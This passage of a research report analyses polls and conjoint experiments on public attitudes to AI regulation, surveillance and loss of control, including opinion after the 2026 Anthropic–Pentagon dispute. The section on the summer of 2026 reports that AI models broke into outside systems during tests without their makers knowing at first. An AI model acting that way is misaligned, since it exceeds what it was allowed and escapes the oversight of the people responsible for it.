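A conjoint experiment reduces the ceiling problem by making people choose between packages. The researcher describes two policies or products side by side, with randomly chosen features, and asks which one the respondent prefers. After thousands of choices, the researcher can work out how much each feature matters by itself. Suppose people ban 57% of the algorithms that collect data without consent and 43% of those that let users decide. Because all the other features vary at random, they balance out, and the lack of consent accounts for the 14-point difference.

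*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) is an early example for AI, using data from 2019. In each of five rounds, 932 people in five countries saw two algorithms and said which one the authorities should prohibit. The algorithms differed in seven ways, including what they did with personal data, whether they discriminated and whether they put people like the respondent out of work. The table shows how many percentage points each harmful feature added to the chance that people chose to prohibit an algorithm.

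| Country | Collects data without consent | Discriminates | High risk of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +22 | +17 | +15 |
| United Kingdom | +14 | +10 | +11 |
| China | +9 (weak evidence) | No clear effect | +7 |
| India | +8 | No clear effect | +7 (for a somewhat high risk) |
| Chile | No clear effect | +9 | +11 |

In Germany and Britain, taking data without consent was at least as strong a reason for a ban as discrimination or unemployment. In Chile, unemployment and discrimination mattered, but privacy apparently did not. These results are more encouraging for campaigners who want limits on data collection in Germany and Britain than for those in Chile. The differences between countries are only rough, because the samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and all came from online panels.

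Ehret did not include an algorithm that resists human control. The closest match was one that nobody can understand, which bothered people in Germany, Britain and Chile more than people in China and India. Ehret also told respondents that the harm would happen, whereas a campaigner has to convince them of it. That is harder for rogue AI than for data collection, which most people have already experienced.

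Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied the design of the rules themselves in a much larger conjoint experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared pairs of proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each.

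Every participant read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then judged proposals for each area. Researchers often link policing with surveillance and bias, and warfare with the erosion of human control, so comparing the areas gives some evidence about the two framings. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three areas, but views on who should write the rules and how much of the world they should cover varied by area.

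| Area | Governments or technology companies? | International or national rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | No clear preference | Slightly more for international |
| Policing | Governments | Slightly more for international |
| Warfare | Governments | Clearly more for international |

People seem to think a danger that crosses borders needs international rules, so a loss-of-control message might raise support for a treaty more than a surveillance message would. More surprisingly, people preferred to have the government write the rules for police forces, even though the police are part of the state. But the only alternative they were given was technology companies, and they might have preferred a court or an independent regulator.

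Every respondent in Lundgren and Tallberg's study read about all three areas, so it wasn't a framing experiment. But the order was random, so researchers could compare answers about only the first area each person saw. At that point, a third of the sample had read only about policing, and another third only about warfare. Even that comparison wouldn't show whether people wanted data limits or tests, because "people's safety against AI harms" is too general a goal.

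### Who would people trust to oversee advanced AI?

People can want strict rules for AI and still distrust everyone who might enforce them. After asking about monitoring, Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose some form of oversight, partnerships between countries and partnerships between government and business were the most popular choices, ahead of both the US government and private firms.

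People who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to favor partnerships between countries. Each extra point on the ten-point importance scale was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a partnership over "none of the above", compared with 12% higher odds for the US government and 9% lower odds for private firms. Concern about China leading in AI was instead associated with a preference for the US government or American companies. A loss-of-control message that presents rogue AI as everyone's problem might therefore win support for different institutions than one that presents it as a reason to stay ahead of China.

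Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some respondents may have meant it literally, and people who fear surveillance would have good reason to reject every option. Running an AI system also differs from regulating it. A person might want a company to run the system and the government to inspect it, but the question allowed only one answer.

### What if controlling AI means watching people?

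Some rules against rogue AI are themselves a form of surveillance, because an authority has to collect information to find out who is building or using dangerous systems. The rules differ greatly in whose information the authority collects.

| What the authority monitors | How it might work | Who gives up information |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sellers report who buys advanced AI chips and where they go | Mainly the owners of large data centres |
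| Customers | Cloud companies check the identity of anyone who rents a lot of computing power | Businesses, universities and a few individuals |
| Users | AI companies scan conversations for signs of dangerous use | Potentially everyone with an account |

People who worry about surveillance have little reason to oppose tests before release or incident reports, which make companies reveal more about their products. They have much more reason to oppose a rule that makes AI companies scan private conversations (the last row of the table). In Ehret's experiment, Germans were 22 points more likely to ban an algorithm that took data without consent, and such scanning would involve something similar. The protest example that Karpa and Rochlitz tested suggests that resistance would grow further if people thought the authorities might use the information against political opponents.

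The RAND study's finding that 78% of respondents rated monitoring at 6 or more is inconclusive, because Sargent and colleagues asked about monitoring AI systems "for safety", and respondents could easily have pictured engineers testing a machine in a laboratory. Yet the proposals they review include licences for operators, inspections of the places where companies train AI, and real-time technical reports from systems in use. Those reports could include what users type, depending on how an authority designed them.

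Bullock and colleagues came a little closer by asking about a global ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans. Enforcing such a ban would require inspecting data centres or tracking chips, but the question did not mention inspections. Average support was 4.64 out of 7, almost the same as for banning smarter-than-human AI outright (4.66), so naming the data centres did not reduce support. Neither study asked about monitoring chips, customers or users, so neither can show how much resistance these rules would meet.

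A conjoint experiment could measure whether framing changes which regulations people support. Researchers would show people a surveillance message, a loss-of-control message or neither, then ask them to judge proposals that vary in what the authority monitors, who does the monitoring and whether the police may see the results. If the surveillance message reduced support for scanning conversations but not for tracking AI chips, campaigners against rogue AI could keep the support of people who fear surveillance by asking for controls on hardware. If it reduced support for both, campaigns against surveillance and rogue AI would be competing over the law, even among people worried about both dangers.

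## What happened to other worries when one danger filled the news in 2026?

Twice in 2026, a danger of AI drew heavy news coverage. In March, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon put surveillance and autonomous weapons in the same story. Concern about surveillance, privacy and discrimination did not clearly fall over the year that included the dispute. From July to September, much of the coverage was about AI systems that had escaped their makers' control. The before-and-after figures for that summer cover only AI in general, so they can't show whether fear of rogue AI displaced those three concerns.

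### Why are news events weaker tests than experiments?

News coverage has three advantages over the five headlines that Hoes and Gilardi showed people. It goes on for weeks, reaches people through friends and television, and describes events they know to be real.

The drawback is that people aren't randomly assigned to see the news. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. A researcher could compare them with the other 31%, but people who follow AI news probably had different views of AI to begin with. Pollsters therefore compare current public opinion with earlier polls, but anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the result. In 2026, those other changes included the midterm election campaign and local fights over data centres.

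Existing trends also distort before-and-after comparisons. Suppose 50% of people are very worried about surveillance in January, 52% in April and 54% in July. A story about rogue AI then breaks, and the figure is still 54% in October. Comparing July with October would show no crowding out. But if the earlier trend would have taken the figure to 56%, the story may have lowered it by two points. The opposite mistake is easier to make, because a rise that was already under way looks like the effect of the latest event.

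Most pollsters also question different people each time, so chance affects both results. If each poll has a margin of error of four points, the margin of error for the change between them is √(4² + 4²), or nearly six points.

### Surveillance and autonomous weapons in one story

In March 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public over how the military could use Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon barred the model and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

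Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, describes a poll of 2,200 adults conducted from 6 to 8 March. Of respondents, 76% were concerned that AI tools could enable unprecedented government surveillance of American citizens, and 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment.

Morning Consult conducted the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with an interest in the result. A week earlier, the group's president and its vice president of policy had joined other former defence and intelligence officials in asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The numbers may well be accurate, but the wording of the questions helped raise them. Calling surveillance "unprecedented" makes it sound bad, and the alternative to human judgment was leaving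 decisions about killing entirely to AI, which few people would defend.

Less alarming wording produced a very different answer two weeks later. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults about the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", 45% supported it and 44% opposed it. Someone could support that and still worry about unprecedented monitoring of citizens, so the two polls don't contradict each other. The gap between them resembles the one between security and civil-liberties messages. In the Quinnipiac poll, Gen Z opposed the military's use of AI surveillance by 58% to 36%, while baby boomers supported it by 53% to 36%.

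Quinnipiac also found that 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it. People agreed more about who should make the final decision. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey from 31 March to 2 April, 53% trusted military leaders more than AI systems to decide on the use of deadly force, while 3% trusted the AI systems more.

Autonomous weapons only partly fit the idea of loss of control. A weapon that picks its own targets, as its commanders intended, kills without human judgment at that moment, but it isn't acting against human intentions or resisting correction. The dispute therefore can't show how a story about rogue AI affects worry about surveillance. It does show what happens when people hear about surveillance and a lack of human oversight together, and whether they then worry less about other AI harms.

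Americans who took a side mostly supported Anthropic. YouGov (2026) found in early March that 44% thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them however it wants. People who expected AI to be bad for society favoured the companies' right to set limits by 52% to 18%, while those who expected it to be good were about evenly divided. Support for these limits was therefore linked to general wariness of AI, but the question didn't separate the limit on surveillance from the limit on weapons.

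### Did other worries fall?

The best comparison comes from two surveys in which YouGov asked the same questions about a year apart. YouGov surveyed 1,132 people from 5 to 7 March 2025 and 1,099 people a few weeks after the dispute became public.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, 2025 | Very concerned, 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned, 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
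| More power for surveillance states | 46% | 52% | 76% | 75% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 53% | 54% | 83% | 81% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 35% | 37% | 64% | 65% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 47% | 57% | 79% | 80% |
| Harmful weapons | 42% | 44% | 70% | 72% |
| End of the human race | 14% | 18% | 37% | 45% |

YouGov asked about 15 harms besides extinction, and the share of people who were very concerned rose for 13 of them, including by ten points for human oversight and six for surveillance. It fell by three points for job losses and by one point for crime, but chance could easily explain both drops.

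About three-quarters of people were already worried about surveillance, so the increase was mainly in how strongly they felt. The share who were "very concerned" rose by six points while the share who were "somewhat concerned" fell by seven, so the total hardly changed.

How large a fall could these surveys have missed? YouGov's published margins give a rough answer.

1. In 2025 the margin of error was 4 points.
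2. In 2026 it was 3.8 points for the full sample, but each person rated only ten of the 15 harms, so about 733 people rated each one. The margin for a single harm was therefore about 3.8 × √(1,099 ÷ 733), or 4.7 points.
3. The margin for a change between the two surveys was √(4² + 4.7²), or about six points.

Strong concern about surveillance thus probably rose by between zero and 12 points, so a fall is unlikely. For privacy the range is from a fall of five points to a rise of seven, and for bias from a fall of four to a rise of eight. A small displacement of either worry could therefore have gone undetected.

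Americans' total concern about extinction rose by eight points over the year, more than chance would easily explain, while their concern about surveillance did not fall. This fits poorly with the theory of a finite pool of worry, unless people became less worried about something unrelated to AI.

### How much of the rise came before the dispute?

Most of the rise in concern about extinction came long before the dispute. When YouGov (2025) repeated the question in late June 2025, 43% were concerned, up from 37% in March. By the spring of 2026 the figure was only two points higher. Strong concern about deepfakes also rose early, from 58% to 63% between March and June 2025, and was still 63% the following spring. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40% to 47% in the same three months and was 46% the following spring.

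Surveillance may be an exception. It was not among the four harms that YouGov said more people had become very concerned about by June 2025. If worry about surveillance rose later, the dispute could have contributed, but so could the government's conduct. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), 60% of the 1,003 people surveyed in mid-June thought government surveillance had increased since Donald Trump became president in 2025.

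That June survey, which YouGov conducted between the two big stories, is mostly about surveillance in general. It found that 72% of respondents were concerned that the government could use surveillance powers against political opponents or to suppress dissent. Thirty-six percent said that American policy places too much importance on security compared with privacy, up from 31% in an earlier edition, YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance*, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Worry about surveillance had evidently not faded in the months after the dispute.

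People agreed less about what to do. 81% wanted transparency about how the government uses AI in its decisions, but only 43% supported banning police from using face recognition, and 35% opposed a ban. Asking about the ban again would help test for crowding out in policy views, because opinion was divided enough to move in either direction.

Support for regulating AI in general was also growing before the summer. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI should be "much more regulated" rose from 41% in March 2025 to 48% a year later. Quinnipiac found that 69% in April 2025 and 74% in March 2026 thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

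Longer trends can also reverse. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Despite the recent rise, the share was about the same in 2026 as in 2023.

### The summer of 2026

Between July and September, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. One of these break-ins was the OpenAI incident that Engagious described to its focus groups. Neither OpenAI nor the hacked company knew about it at first. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of this happening in the next decade at more than 10%.

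These stories are a better test of the distraction hypothesis than the Pentagon dispute because they were about loss of control and extinction and had no obvious link to surveillance. The table shows the questions that pollsters repeated.

| Pollster | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
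| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Navigator Research | They want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| Navigator Research | AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress | 11% (August) | 21% (October) |

These questions measure opinion of AI as a whole, and none is about surveillance, privacy, discrimination or even loss of control. The summer's effect was modest in every row except the last.

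Reuters describes the 39% as the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. But the three-point rise from August could be chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so if the August poll was similar, the margin of error for the change is about four points. August was also an imperfect baseline because the disclosures had already begun.

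More surprisingly, the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was slightly lower after a summer of alarming news. It had jumped from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Perhaps fear of a rogue AI has little influence on the answers because people don't expect one to affect their daily lives. Quinnipiac's September question about human survival would have been a better measure, but the pollster reported no March result to compare it with.

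Other figures from September have the same limitation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Without an earlier answer to the same question, we can't tell whether the news created this fear or people already had it before pollsters began asking.

In Britain, too, the fear was widespread before the September warnings. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. After the warnings, it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. A month later, in *Britons are concerned about AI*, it reported that concern was especially strong around privacy and trust. People were clearly still worried about privacy, but that worry could still have fallen from a higher level.

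Official British statistics provide a baseline for future comparison. In a June 2026 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), 77% of adults named the use of personal data without consent as a negative impact of AI. Only fake news and information ranked higher, at 81%. People could name several impacts, which makes this more like a rating question than a forced choice, so a lower figure in a later survey would be some evidence of crowding out.

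### Asking the same people twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Unlike in ordinary polls, a change in the results can't come from a different mix of respondents, and the margins of error are smaller.

| Opinion | Change among the same people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres in their area | +12.5 points | +9.0 to +16.1 |
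| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +3.4 points | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | −1.4 points | −5.1 to +2.3 |

Annenberg's two survey rounds were poorly timed for studying either story. The first overlapped with the Pentagon dispute, and the second ended on 19 July, before most of the summer's events. Annenberg also asked about privacy only in the second round, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

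In the panel, opposition to local data centres grew by about 12 points within four months. Demand for regulation did not fall and may have risen, and people did not become clearly more pessimistic about AI in general. Opposition to a building isn't the same as worry, but if every new complaint about AI reduced concern about older ones, demand for regulation would probably have fallen. The results also suggest that people can change their minds about one aspect of AI without changing their overall view, so a steady answer about AI in general could hide a change in worry about surveillance.

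Annenberg surveyed 652 people in the second half of June and another 668 from 7 to 19 July. If pollsters randomly assign people to such groups and a major story happens to break between the two, comparing the groups is almost like running an experiment. Only the later group will have seen the news, and anything else will have had only a week or two to change. To detect crowding out this way, pollsters would need to include separate ratings of surveillance and loss of control before anyone knew what the story would be.

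### Did everyone become more worried?

Averages can also hide different trends among groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. After three years of warnings, the figure has risen to 61% among liberals but is almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The change can't be attributed to the summer's news, because the comparison begins in 2023. Liberals may also have become more worried because they don't trust the Trump administration to control AI. But the parties were still far apart after the September warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

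The Pentagon dispute divided people along the same lines. Democrats thought, by 64% to 10%, that AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their technology, while Republicans sided with the military by 47% to 24%. The people most receptive to stories about extinction therefore seem to be largely the same people who wanted limits on the military's use of AI. This is hard to reconcile with a public divided between people who fear the state and people who fear AI itself. For campaigners, the greater danger may be that the public comes to see both causes as Democratic.

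### Attention grew much faster than concern

Only the salience of AI clearly surged during the summer. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks the share of people who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress. That share was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, so most of the increase came within about two months.

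Support for more regulation rose from 60% to 66% between December and October, while the share naming AI as a top issue tripled. Many people who already wanted AI regulated seem to have decided that it was urgent. In the early-summer poll that Jain discusses, few of the voters who thought extinction likely had named AI as a top issue. It took a run of news stories to make AI a priority for more people.

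Even then, AI was level with crime and taxes and far behind the cost of living, which 61% chose. The timing fits the summer's events better than it fits a slow trend. But Navigator's question doesn't show why people chose AI, and some may have been thinking of jobs or data centres.

Because people could pick only five issues, AI's ten-point gain between August and October probably meant that fewer people picked other issues. As with climate change during the pandemic, they may not have become less worried about those issues.

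Surveillance by AI and loss of control both count as "AI" on such a list, so neither had to lose attention when AI gained it. A story about a rogue AI might even help a campaign against face recognition by making politicians more willing to discuss AI. The two issues would compete later, when politicians decide which AI law to pass first.

Navigator also asked people to pick their two greatest concerns about AI, which comes closer to measuring that competition. The most common choice, at 44%, was safety and security, which included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Economic and social effects followed at 35% each. The safety and security category combines harm by people using AI with harm by AI itself, so any growth in its share over the summer could have come from fear of hackers. When people rated the concerns separately, a majority were concerned about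 each one.
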